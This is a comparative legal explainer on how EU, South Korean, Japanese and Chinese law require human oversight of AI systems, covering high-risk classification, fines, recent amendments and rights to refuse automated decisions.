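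A system that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it meets one of the conditions for exemption. In EU law, profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work or financial situation. Software that ranks job applicants or scores borrowers does this, so its maker can't use the exemption.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify. They must document their reasoning and register the system before putting it on the market, but nobody has to approve the decision in advance. National authorities can ask for the documents later.

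The Commission, the EU's executive body, published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026. According to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), the Commission's view is that involving a person makes no difference to whether a system counts as high-risk. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* explains that this is because adding a person does not change the purpose for which the system was made. An employer therefore can't escape the Act by having a recruiter approve every rejection.

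Human involvement still has some relevance because, as the law firm Hogan Lovells points out, it can help show that one of the four conditions applies, for example that the software only improves work a person has already completed. The third condition explicitly mentions human review. A tool that flags unusual marks given by a teacher might stay outside the high-risk category because somebody properly reviews each flag before changing a mark. Human involvement can make this difference only in limited cases, and the profiling rule limits them further.

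The draft also limits how far providers can divide a system into harmless-looking parts. Freshfields, another law firm, reports that this applies to AI agents that coordinate their actions. Only components that are genuinely separable and do strictly procedural or preparatory work may be excluded.

The Commission missed its legal deadline of 2 February 2026 for these guidelines. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, it extended the consultation on the draft to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. The final version will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably use it as a starting point.

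### Fines

Under Article 99, a deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Eduverse, *Remedies and penalties*). The same ceiling applies to providers whose systems breach Article 14. Article 99 does not mention Article 14 by number, but it covers breaches of Article 16, which requires providers to make their systems comply with the section of the Act that contains Article 14 (Eduverse, *Obligations of providers and deployers*). The better-known ceiling of €35 million or 7% applies only to banned practices.

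A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million for leaving CV-screening software unsupervised. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum fine is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, instead of the higher. In July 2026, the AI Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that are too large for the small and medium category but have fewer than 750 employees. This cut the maximum fine for a company with 400 employees and a turnover of €100 million from €15 million to €3 million.

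Authorities must consider the circumstances when they set a fine, including negligence and the measures the company had in place. Each member state also decides how far to fine its public bodies. Benefits offices, schools and police forces are important users of Annex III systems, and in some countries they may face no fine for neglecting oversight.

The AI Omnibus also changed who enforces the duties in some cases. If one company makes both a general-purpose AI model and a system based on it, the Commission's AI Office supervises that system, with exceptions for areas such as regulated products and border management. If the company ignores its decisions, the AI Office can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover. The AI Office has authority over a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. If an unrelated employer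 uses such a company's hiring tool, the AI Office would enforce the design duty and a national authority would enforce the operator duty.

### What the 2026 amendment changed

The AI Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after publication, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). It changed when Articles 14 and 26 apply, which products they cover and the provisions around them, but not their wording. The list of amendments in the signed text, the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), goes from Article 11 to Article 17 and from Article 25 to Article 27.

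| | Before | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Start for Annex III systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Start for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 for most of those products | Applies in full | Commission may limit it where product law protects people equally well |
| AI in machinery | AI Act applies directly | Machinery law must reflect the Act's design requirements |
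| AI literacy of staff | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support its development |
| Commission guidelines on Article 26 | Not required | Required |

The changes for regulated products, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, may outlast the delay. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements because product law already offers equal or better protection. It may limit Article 14 but not Article 26. The overall level of protection must not fall, so the practical effect depends on how strictly the Commission judges whether product law is equivalent to the Act.

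Machinery is exempt from a different part of the oversight rules. Most of the AI Act no longer applies to it directly, and the Commission must instead add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Those additions must reflect the section containing Article 14, plus four other articles, which do not include Article 26. The maker of an AI-controlled press will still have to build it so that people can oversee it. A factory that uses it will have no duty under the AI Act to assign trained people to do so, although workplace safety law may require something similar.

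Fewer product features will count as high-risk. The amendment excludes AI used solely for purposes such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation, unless a failure would endanger health or safety.

According to the recitals, the exemption for existing systems depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If a vendor sells its first copy of a CV-screening product in November 2027, it can keep selling the same design under the exemption. An employer that buys the product in 2030 would then have no oversight duty under the Act, even though it never used the software before the deadline.

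The AI literacy duty in Article 4 has applied since February 2025 and is the only duty related to human oversight that companies must follow today. It is now weaker because companies no longer have to guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level of AI literacy. Article 26's requirement that overseers have the necessary training is stricter and has not changed, but it will not apply until the new dates.

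### The missing standard

Article 14 does not specify what makes oversight "effective" in a particular product. The EU's usual solution is a *harmonised standard*, a technical document that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it complies with the legal requirements it covers. Companies may use another method, but they must then show that it meets the requirements.

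The standards bodies CEN and CENELEC cover human oversight, logging and transparency in the draft standard prEN 18229-1. Standards for the Act were still late in July 2026, when lawmakers moved the start dates, but the new dates are fixed. If the oversight standard is late again, providers will still have to comply with Article 14 from December 2027, but without an agreed method for doing so. CEN and CENELEC also have to find a way to test whether oversight works, which is much harder than checking that a stop button exists.

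National guidance fills part of the gap. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a detailed guideline on Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*. It refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024, but the article has not changed since. Following the guideline does not create the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard would. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on deployers' duties, separate from those on classification.

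### Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies in the meantime

Even when it fully applies, the AI Act will not give a rejected applicant a right to human review. It gives applicants the right to complain to an authority and, for most Annex III uses, to have the system's role in the decision explained. The right to an explanation formally began to apply in August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems. The rules that define those systems do not apply until December 2027, so probably no one can use the right yet.

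The GDPR does contain a right to human review, and the AI Act leaves it in place. Under Article 22, an organisation may leave a decision with legal or similarly significant effects entirely to software in only three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it.
- The person has explicitly consented.

In the first and third situations, the organisation must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. In the second, the authorising law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require human intervention to be one of them. Fines for breaching the article can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, which is more than the AI Act's maximum fine for neglecting oversight.

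In guidelines revised in 2018, the EU's data protection authorities took the view that a decision is still "solely" automated if an employee's involvement is only a token gesture. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Court of Justice went further in the SCHUFA case. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, the credit agency, how it had calculated her score. It gave her only a general outline, citing trade secrecy. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only supplied the score and the bank decided whether to lend.

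The court rejected this argument because it would have left a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the woman could not demand an explanation of the score from SCHUFA, and the bank probably could not provide one. The court therefore treated the score itself as a decision when the lender relies heavily on it. The German court that referred the case had noted that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so organisations must comply with it even if nobody objects.

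Since the judgment, whether Article 22 applies depends on how much weight the score carries, but the court did not set a threshold. A lender that treats the score as one factor among several, and often lends to people with low scores, may still fall outside the article.

The GDPR and the AI Act therefore leave different gaps. Article 22 of the GDPR already restricts employers from letting software reject applicants without any human involvement. It does not apply when a recruiter makes the decision after seriously considering a software ranking, and the AI Act's oversight duties will not cover that case until December 2027.

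The Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025, in a bill separate from the AI Omnibus. A lender that relies on the contract exception can face the objection that automation is not "necessary" because an employee could have made the decision. The proposal would allow the automated decision even if an employee could have made it. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes the change as a move away from a general ban. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) fears that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Industry supporters say the change would clarify a rule that companies find hard to apply.

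The proposal is not law. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that the first compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments, appeared to drop the changes to Article 22. The Council agreed its formal negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reported on 22 October that talks with the European Parliament would follow. Members of the Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Article 22 continues to apply in its current form unless the two institutions agree on a different text.

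## What does South Korea's AI Basic Act require?

South Korea's AI Basic Act requires companies that offer high-impact AI to ensure that people manage and supervise it. The duty has applied since 22 January 2026, almost two years before the EU's oversight duties are due to start. It usually doesn't cover systems in which a person carefully reviews each decision, because that review tends to take them out of the high-impact category. The government can fine a company for poor supervision only if the company has defied an order to correct it.

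### The duty in Article 34

Human supervision is one of five main duties in Article 34. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, the other four require a company to run a risk management plan, explain the system's results as far as technically possible, protect users, and document its safety measures.

The Act states the supervision duty in a single phrase, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *SK AI Framework Act Comparison Table* (2025) translates as "human management and supervision of high-impact AI". Unlike Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the phrase does not mention understanding, overriding or stopping the system. It does not mention training either.

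Two kinds of company have to comply. An *AI developer* develops AI and provides it to others, while an *AI-using operator* offers a product or service that uses a developer's AI. If a recruitment website ranks job applicants using software from a specialist company, the specialist is the developer and the website is the AI-using operator. If the website had built the software itself, it would be both.

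### What the guidelines add

After the Act took effect, the Ministry of Science and ICT, which enforces it, issued five guidelines, including one on the responsibilities of companies that offer high-impact AI. In an analysis for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, Eichen shows how the ministry divides human supervision between the two kinds of company.

| Part of supervision | Developer | AI-using operator |
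|---|---|---|
| When people should intervene | Designs the criteria | Applies the criteria and stays able to pause, restart or disable the system |
| How people intervene | Builds error detection, an emergency stop and diagnostic tools | Gives staff access to the diagnostic tools and an override |
| Periodic inspection | Plans inspections, decides how often they take place and names the people responsible | Does the same for its own operations |
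| Training | Trains operators to run the system, recognise common errors and respond to them | Trains end users on what the system can and cannot do |

For the recruitment website, the developer might require a person to review any batch in which the software rejects more than 90% of applicants. It would also build a button that halts the ranking. The company running the website would have to follow the 90% rule, let its staff overrule a ranking, and inspect the system regularly.

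The guidelines therefore contain both a design duty and an operator duty. Under the risk management provisions, both companies should also appoint people with technical, legal and ethical expertise who work independently of the development team. These people need not be the ones who watch the system day to day. A small company can give the risk management role to someone who has another job, according to a summary of the September 2025 drafts, Bae, Kim & Lee's *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines Under the Framework Act* (2025).

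If an AI-using operator has not materially changed the system, the Act's implementing decree allows it to adopt the developer's measures for risk management, explanation and user protection instead of repeating that work. Eichen notes that this does not extend to supervision or record-keeping, so the operator must organise its own supervision even if the developer has fully complied.

### Which parts are binding

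The Act and its Enforcement Decree, which covers matters the Act delegates to the government, are legally binding, but the guidelines are not. Eichen describes both the decree and the guidelines as "interpretive rather than legally binding", which is accurate only for the guidelines.

A ministerial notice on the duties of high-impact AI companies is also supposed to sit between the decree and the guidelines. The 2025 draft of the notice set out specific measures for risk management, explanation and user protection, while the guideline contained the details of human supervision. On 8 December 2026, employers were still complaining that the ministry had not finalised the notice (김, 2026, *경총 “AI 기본법 제재 유예 더 늘려야”…중소·스타트업도 “준비 안 됐다”*, ETNews).

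The emergency stop, the override and the regular inspections are therefore recommended ways to comply with one binding phrase. A company without an emergency stop does not automatically break the law, but the ministry could still cite the lack of one as evidence that nobody was really supervising the system.

### The two-step test for high-impact AI

Under Article 33, a company must check whether its AI is high-impact before offering it. The ministry's guidelines describe a two-step test, and a system has to meet both steps to count as high-impact.

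Step one concerns the area of use. The Act's definition, in the English version published by CSET as *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, lists ten areas:

- energy supply
- drinking water production
- health care services
- medical devices
- nuclear materials and facilities
- biometric analysis for criminal investigations and arrests
- judgments that greatly affect a person's rights and obligations, "such as employment and loan assessments"
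- transport
- decisions by public bodies that affect the public, such as checking who qualifies for a service
- student assessment, from early childhood to secondary school

The government can add areas by decree, but the ministry's 2025 draft added none. The item on employment and loans is the most open-ended because it gives only examples. *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (이, 2026), a lawyer's column for the news site iNews24, suggests that the item could also cover promotions and insurance underwriting. A company's own industry doesn't matter, so a maker of car parts falls under the employment area if it uses AI to screen applicants.

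The second step is to determine whether the system could significantly affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. Bae, Kim & Lee's *AI Basic Act Guideline Commentary Series (3)* (2025) says companies should consider how important the right is and how much the AI increases the risk to it. Eichen adds that for decisions about individuals, it matters whether the decision greatly changes someone's rights and whether they can recover from the harm. Losing a job offer would probably matter more than waiting an extra day for an answer.

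A company that is still unsure whether its system is high-impact can ask the ministry, but only after doing its own assessment. The ministry's answer is administrative guidance and does not bind a court. The iNews24 column advises companies to keep a record of their reasons even when they conclude that a system is not high-impact, because they may otherwise be unable to prove that they checked.

### How human review takes a system out of the category

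The second step contains an exemption for human review. According to Eichen, a system is usually not high-impact if someone with the power to decide seriously examines its output and then makes the decision themselves. The system is more likely to be high-impact if the review is largely a formality or the decision is in practice based on the output.

Consider three ways of using the same loan software:

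| How the lender uses the software | Likely result under the guidelines | Does Article 34 require human supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| It approves and rejects applications automatically | High-impact | Yes |
| An employee clicks "approve" on every recommendation | Probably high-impact | Probably |
| A loan officer with authority studies each file and decides | Generally not high-impact | Generally not |

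The supervision duty therefore mostly covers systems whose individual decisions nobody reviews properly. The guidelines require criteria for intervening in those systems and a way to stop the software, but don't require a person to check each loan. A lender that already has careful loan officers usually has no duty under Article 34 to keep them, but if it replaces them with automatic decisions, the supervision duty begins to apply.

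Applicants whose files get this review lose other protections, because Article 34, including its duties on explanation and user protection, does not apply at all to a system outside the category. The lender also does not have to tell applicants that it uses AI unless the system is generative. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, by contrast, a person's involvement does not affect whether most systems are high-risk.

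How much human review is enough depends on the facts of each case. The iNews24 column contrasts software that corrects spelling in CVs with software that scores and ranks applicants. The first only helps the recruiter, but the second effectively decides who is rejected if the recruiter copies its ranking. A person's name on the approval form would be a weak defence. A screen with only an "approve" button could even count against the company, since it suggests the review was a formality.

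Human review is only one factor in whether a system counts as high-impact, and for some systems it does not matter. The status of medical devices, for instance, depends on how a separate law on digital medical products classifies them. The exemption for systems with human review comes from the non-binding guidelines. The Act defines high-impact AI by its area of use and potential effects, without mentioning human review, so a court could decide that a system is high-impact even though a person reviews its output.

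### Who is only a user

The loan example assumes that the lender counts as an AI business operator, which is uncertain. The Act covers organisations that provide AI or provide products and services that use it. An organisation that only uses AI for its own work may count as a user, with no duty to supervise it.

Some cases are easy to classify. A studio that makes a video with OpenAI's Sora is a user, according to Shin & Kim's *인공지능 기본법과 콘텐츠 산업* (2026). Another iNews24 column, 이's *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야* (2026), explains that a company does not become an AI-using operator just because its staff summarise internal documents with a chatbot.

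The Act is difficult to apply to organisations that use AI internally to make decisions about people outside. On 16 November 2026, the lawyer Kang Ji-won gave the example of a bank that builds its own loan-screening AI. The bank provides its customers with loans, not AI, so it could argue that it is neither a developer nor an AI-using operator. It might then have no duty to tell applicants about the AI, and people who don't know about it are less able to challenge the result. ZDNet Korea's *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026) reports that Kang said the wording leaves room for this argument, but did not claim that such banks are exempt.

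The same reasoning could apply to employers and hospitals, since an employer provides jobs and a hospital provides treatment. If a hospital bought its diagnostic software, the developer would still have to build in an emergency stop, but Article 34 might not require anyone at the hospital to use it. If a bank or hospital built its own software, the Act might not require anyone to supervise it.

Other readings are possible. The column on high-impact AI treats the car parts maker as a company that needs to assess its hiring software. According to Eichen, the duty to notify people about AI appears to apply when an operator uses a high-impact system to provide a service, which could describe a bank. Businesses also seem unsure that internal use is exempt. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reported that in October 2026 the Federation of Korean Industries requested 19 changes to the law and objected that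 AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as services for outside customers.

### Fines and the grace period

A breach of the supervision duty does not lead directly to a fine. Article 40 allows the ministry to investigate a suspected breach, visit the company and demand data. If it confirms the breach, it can order the company to stop or correct what it is doing. Article 43 then allows a fine of up to KRW 30 million, about $20,000, on any of three grounds:

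- defying a ministry order
- failing to give the required notice that a product or service uses high-impact or generative AI
- failing to appoint a representative in South Korea, for foreign companies that need one

Poor supervision is not on this list. If the recruitment website left its rankings unsupervised, the ministry could order it to assign staff to supervise them, and could fine it only if it disobeyed. But the ministry could fine the website immediately for failing to give notice that it uses AI. The maximum fine is the same for every company, regardless of turnover.

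Even this route is mostly unavailable for now. In November 2025, the Ministry of Science and ICT announced a grace period of at least one year for fines. It will also generally postpone investigations during that time, except in cases of serious harm such as a death or a human rights violation, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The supervision duty still applies, and Eichen notes that the ministry can still issue corrective orders. With few investigations, however, it will seldom have the evidence to issue them.

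The grace period is due to end in January 2027. On 8 December 2026 the Korea Enterprises Federation, which represents employers, said it had asked the government for an extension because the detailed standards were not ready. The government had not announced a decision.

### Is the law too weak or too heavy?

Some critics say the government has left the law with little force. In the opinion article *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, Kyoungsic Min of the privacy consultancy VeraSafe discussed the September 2025 draft decree. Min called the law's regulatory functions "largely symbolic" and quoted official documents that likened the grace period to a regulatory moratorium. Min also objected that companies using AI would not need to take separate measures if the developer had met its obligations. That objection no longer holds for human supervision, since operators must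 arrange their own, but the points about delay and small fines still stand.

Business groups have mostly complained about the burden. Think tank researchers 김 and 오마르 (2025) argue in *통합적 접근의 명암* that labels such as "high-impact" create paperwork without making companies more accountable. Startups worried that a single investigation could cripple them, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act*. In a survey presented at the National Assembly in January 2026, only 2% of 101 startups said they had a plan and were preparing to comply.

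Both complaints can be true, because a careful small company may spend a lot on assessments and documents, while a large one that neglects supervision risks a fine it would barely notice.

The ministry responds that it follows a "minimum regulation" approach and helps companies comply before it punishes them. It runs a free help desk. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the desk had received 461 online questions by late September 2026, 117 of them about whether a system was high-impact. Seon Ji-won, a law professor at Hanyang University, told the newspaper that people could reasonably disagree about what counts as a "significant" effect. Seon wants the government to define the term in the Act or a binding decree instead of a notice.

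The government is revising the guidelines, with a target of January 2027 and a deadline in the first half of that year, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). On 6 November 2026, it also adopted a general policy on AI legislation, as reported in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* (김, 2026). The policy is that ministries should clarify existing standards for companies before adding new duties, but should legislate quickly if AI misuse creates a real danger to life or rights that current law can't handle.

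Clearer guidelines would still have to settle questions about human review. At the November seminar, Kang pointed out that a company cannot rely on the fact that a person made the final decision if that person consulted an AI score. Someone has to determine how much the score affected the outcome. Kang also asked whether insurance pricing and automated investing belong in the high-impact category.

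At the same event, Jeong Jun-hwa, a researcher at the National Assembly Research Service, said that AI agents can complete many steps before anyone looks at the result, so a check at the end may come too late. But requiring approval at every step would remove much of the benefit of using an agent. Jeong suggested deciding in advance which actions need a person's approval and which the agent may take alone.

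Members of the National Assembly have also proposed changes. One bill would classify AI that strongly influences job assignments, workloads and personnel management as high-impact. Another would require companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do. Both were among nine amendment bills introduced between late June and early August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). The amendments that did take effect on 21 July 2026 mainly promote the use of AI, including in the public sector.

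### The right to refuse a fully automated decision

The AI Basic Act does not give a rejected applicant a right to human review. The guidelines advise companies to let users object to decisions and ask for explanations, but their advice on user protection is not binding. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act, South Korea's main data protection law, has provided a stronger right since March 2024.

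Under Article 37-2, people may refuse a decision made entirely by an automated system if it significantly affects their rights or obligations. The organisation must then stop applying the decision or take another suitable step, such as having a person reprocess the case, unless it has a justifiable reason not to. People may also ask for an explanation. The article does not cover certain automated decisions by public authorities.

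The right to refuse does not apply if the organisation relied on the person's consent, a specific legal basis or the need to conclude or perform a contract. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to human intervention when an automated decision rests on consent or a contract. Loans usually involve both consent and a contract, so many rejected borrowers in South Korea may be able to demand an explanation but not a new decision by a human.

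Min expects the data protection law to matter more than the AI Basic Act because a strong agency enforces it. But Article 37-2 of the data protection law covers only fully automated decisions, so it also stops applying when a loan officer genuinely makes the decision. An applicant whose file a loan officer has reviewed carefully may therefore have no right to refuse the decision under Article 37-2 and no protection under Article 34 of the AI Basic Act, even if the officer relied partly on a flawed score.

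## Do Japan's and China's laws require human oversight?

Japan's AI Promotion Act does not require human oversight. China's 2023 measures on generative AI mainly control what AI services publish, and they do not require anyone to supervise decisions about people. Other Chinese rules come closer, especially one that gives people the right to refuse decisions made only by software, so how strict China appears depends on which of its laws a comparison includes.

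### What Japan's Act requires of businesses

Under Article 7 of Japan's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development, and Utilization of Artificial Intelligence-related Technology* (2025), in Japanese Law Translation's English text, companies are "to endeavor" to become more efficient and create new industries by using AI actively. They also "must cooperate" with the measures that national and local governments take under the Act.

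The first part encourages companies to use more AI and does not mention supervising it. The second is firmer, but its demands depend on what the government decides to do. None of the Act's 28 articles requires a company to assign someone to watch a system, build in an override or let a rejected applicant ask for a human. The nearest provision is a general principle in Article 3, which states that misuse of AI can lead to crime, leaks of personal data and copyright infringement, and calls for transparency and "other necessary measures" in response.

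Article 7 of Japan's Act covers anyone who intends to use AI in their business. A Japanese bank that builds its own loan software is therefore clearly subject to the Act, whereas a South Korean bank that does the same might argue that it falls outside that country's AI Basic Act. However, Japan's Act gives the Japanese bank no supervision duty.

### What the Japanese government can do instead

Under Article 16, the government studies cases in which the misuse of AI has infringed people's rights, considers how to respond, and gives companies guidance and advice. If a recruitment website's software kept rejecting older applicants, officials could examine the case and advise the company to have staff check the rejections. They could not fine the company under the Act for ignoring that advice.

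Chambers' legal guide *AI Regulation in Japan* describes this guidance as a response to companies that violate their obligations. Article 16 is worded more broadly and lets the government draw on its studies to advise any business. This matters in practice because the Act contains few obligations to violate.

The government can also publish what it finds. Article 16 does not expressly mention naming companies, but it ends with a general power to take "other necessary measures". An official outline of the Act from Japanese Law Translation lists "announcement" alongside guidance and advice, and Chambers says the government may disclose information publicly. The Act does not specify when officials should name a company or whether the company can reply first.

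Japanese investigators have little power to compel answers. Article 25 allows the AI Strategic Headquarters, a body of all cabinet ministers chaired by the Prime Minister, to request documents from public bodies. It can also ask others for help if it considers this particularly necessary. A company that refused might breach its duty to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for this. South Korea's ministry, by contrast, can visit a company and demand data.

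The Act also requires the government to review how it is working and make changes if necessary, so oversight duties could still come later.

### What Japan's guidelines add

Japan has two sets of AI guidelines, which Hamamoto (2026) treats as separate documents in *What Actually Changed in Version 1.2 of Japan's AI Business Operator Guidelines*. The government issues one set under Article 13 of the Act, which requires guidelines that follow international norms. The other, the AI Guidelines for Business, is older than the Act. The communications ministry (MIC) and the economy ministry (METI) first published it in April 2024, according to the law firm Oh-Ebashi (2026).

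Neither set of guidelines is binding. Article 13 requires the government to write guidelines but does not require companies to follow them. A lawyer might argue that ignoring them breaches the duty to cooperate in Article 7, but even if a court agreed, there would be no penalty.

The first edition of the business guidelines covered human judgment under the heading of fairness. It advised companies to consider having a person step in at suitable moments, so that AI does not make every decision alone. A company could arguably follow this advice by considering human involvement and deciding against it.

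The phrase "human-centric" is common in Japanese AI policy. The government adopted the Social Principles of Human-Centric AI in 2019, according to J-AISI's *Factsheet of AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). The phrase describes a general aim, so a coder should not count it as a requirement that somebody supervise a system.

Version 1.2 of the business guidelines, published on 31 March 2026, is the first to define AI agents and "physical AI" such as robots. Agents are hard for humans to oversee because they carry out a series of steps without waiting for approval. While the ministries were preparing the update, a member of METI's expert group suggested limiting the permissions companies give to agents and running them in isolated environments, but was unsure whether such security advice belonged in the guidelines, according to the minutes of the group's February 2026 meeting. At the next meeting,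 in March, members asked for concrete measures such as sandboxing and for basic principles on dividing responsibility between agents and people, according to the minutes.

These proposals limit the damage an agent can do when nobody is watching. For example, a company might let a purchasing agent spend up to ¥50,000 and give it no access to other accounts. These limits could protect the company better than an employee who approves hundreds of purchases a day without reading them. They would protect a job applicant less, because an agent needs very few permissions to reject someone unfairly.

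The guidelines still have some practical weight. According to METI's July 2025 slides, they are meant to support voluntary efforts, with stronger measures for greater risks. They give separate advice to developers, providers and users of AI. The annex contains checklists, worksheets and worked examples, according to MIC and METI's *AI事業者ガイドライン（第1.2版） 別添（付属資料）概要* (2026). Oh-Ebashi says the ministries have also been considering a handbook and support tools such as a chatbot.

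Companies can make the guidelines binding on each other by contract. If a bank's contract with a software supplier requires the supplier to follow them, the bank can enforce that promise in court, but a rejected loan applicant usually cannot because they are not a party to the contract. Officials can also use the guidelines as a standard when they advise a company under Article 16.

The guidelines' length makes them harder to follow in practice. The AI company TIMEWELL counts 42 pages of main text and 185 pages of annexes. In slides from March 2026, the ministries acknowledged that the growing guidelines also need to suit local governments and small businesses that are only starting to manage AI risks.

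### China's 2023 measures mainly supervise content

China's Interim Measures for generative AI exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. The measures therefore cover a chatbot app but normally not a bank's internal scoring software.

The translation in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), part of an online collection of AI laws, shows where people come into the process:

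| Article | What the provider must do | What the provision controls |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Write clear labelling rules, train the staff who label data, and check samples of their work | Preparation of training data |
| 14 | Stop and remove illegal content, correct the model and report to the authorities | The system's output |
| 15 | Offer an easy way to complain, publish time limits and reply | Handling of public complaints |
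| 19 | Cooperate with inspections and explain training data, labelling rules and algorithms | The company |

Article 8 is the most specific about people. It requires companies to train and supervise the workers who label data, which means attaching descriptions or ratings to the examples from which a model learns. A worker might mark thousands of draft answers as acceptable or unacceptable, but has no control over the finished chatbot. Article 8 does not require anyone to watch for dangerous advice once the chatbot is in use.

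Article 14 comes closer to a power to stop the system, since it requires providers to stop generating illegal content they discover. But an automatic filter could do this without human review. The duty also covers only illegal content, so a legal but badly wrong answer would not trigger it.

The complaints procedure in Article 15 is useful to someone whom a chatbot has falsely described as a criminal. The provider must handle the complaint and report the outcome, but the article does not require a human to decide the complaint. Nor was the article written for people who want a loan refusal reconsidered.

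The penalties are also fairly general, and the Measures contain no fines of their own. Authorities first apply other laws, such as those on cybersecurity and personal information. If those laws contain no penalty, authorities can issue a warning, public criticism or an order to correct the problem. They can suspend the service if the provider refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

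### Supervision by the state

The "oversight" in the translated title of Chapter IV of the Measures refers to officials inspecting companies. Generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities.

State supervision differs from human oversight of an AI system. An inspector examines a company from outside, often before launch or after something has gone wrong, and acts by giving the company an order. A human overseer works with the system while it runs and can reject a particular output. For example, an inspector who approves a bank's loan software may never see an application, whereas a loan officer can overrule the software on the application she is handling but cannot order other banks to fix the same fault.

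A keyword search for "oversight" or "supervision" would confuse human oversight of AI systems with state supervision of AI services. It would also give China a high score for the wrong reason, because the state's power to suspend a service resembles an overseer's power to stop a system. The EU and South Korea have inspectors too, but they get no points for this in the codebook's row on overseers' powers.

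State supervision can lead to human oversight indirectly if officials check whether a company has assigned competent people. In that case, a coder should credit the requirement to assign them, not the inspection.

### "Manual intervention" in recommendation algorithms

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which have applied since 1 March 2022, mention human intervention. Toner, Creemers and Webster (2022), in *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, translate Article 11 as requiring "mechanisms for manual intervention and autonomous user choice". The rules cover systems that personalise, rank or filter information, and systems that dispatch work, such as by assigning orders to delivery riders.

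The rest of the sentence requires companies to prominently display information that fits "mainstream value orientations" on front pages, in lists of popular searches and in pop-up windows. An editor at a news app might override the algorithm by moving an official announcement above a celebrity story that it ranked first. The purpose of this intervention is to control what the public sees, and the article does not help people harmed by an automated decision.

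Article 14 limits such intervention by forbidding companies to manipulate search rankings or popular topics to influence public opinion. Editors must therefore be able to promote approved content, but may not use the same controls to run their own campaigns.

Article 17 gives users more direct control. They can switch off personalised recommendations, which stops the system only for their own feed, or delete the labels the system uses to profile them. If an algorithm has a major influence on their rights or interests, the company must explain it. A company that ignores the article may receive a warning, then a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan if it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious.

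The provisions also require companies that assign work by algorithm to protect workers' pay and rest. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), an article on a technology policy website, reports that algorithm audits of ride-hailing and food delivery platforms now require a human override. The 2022 provisions contain no such requirement, so a coder would have to find the rule that imposes it before awarding points for it.

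### The right to refuse an automated decision

Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, which took effect in November 2021, is much closer to human oversight of decisions. It covers automated decisions that may significantly affect a person's rights and interests, so it could apply to a refused loan or a rejected job application. According to the translation in the National People's Congress' *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), the person can ask the organisation to explain the decision and can refuse one made only by automated means.

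If an online lender's software rejects an application, Article 24 allows the applicant to ask why and refuse to accept the decision. But it doesn't specify what the lender must do next. It sets no deadline and doesn't require someone with authority to review the application. The natural reading is that if the lender still wants to make a decision, a person has to take part in it. Article 22 of the GDPR is more explicit, since it entitles people to human intervention in certain cases.

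China's Article 24 is broader than South Korea's equivalent in that it has no exception for decisions based on a contract or consent. South Korea's exception often leaves borrowers with no right to refuse an automated decision about their loan.

Like the other two, however, it covers only decisions made entirely by software, and it does not define how much human involvement exempts a decision from the article.

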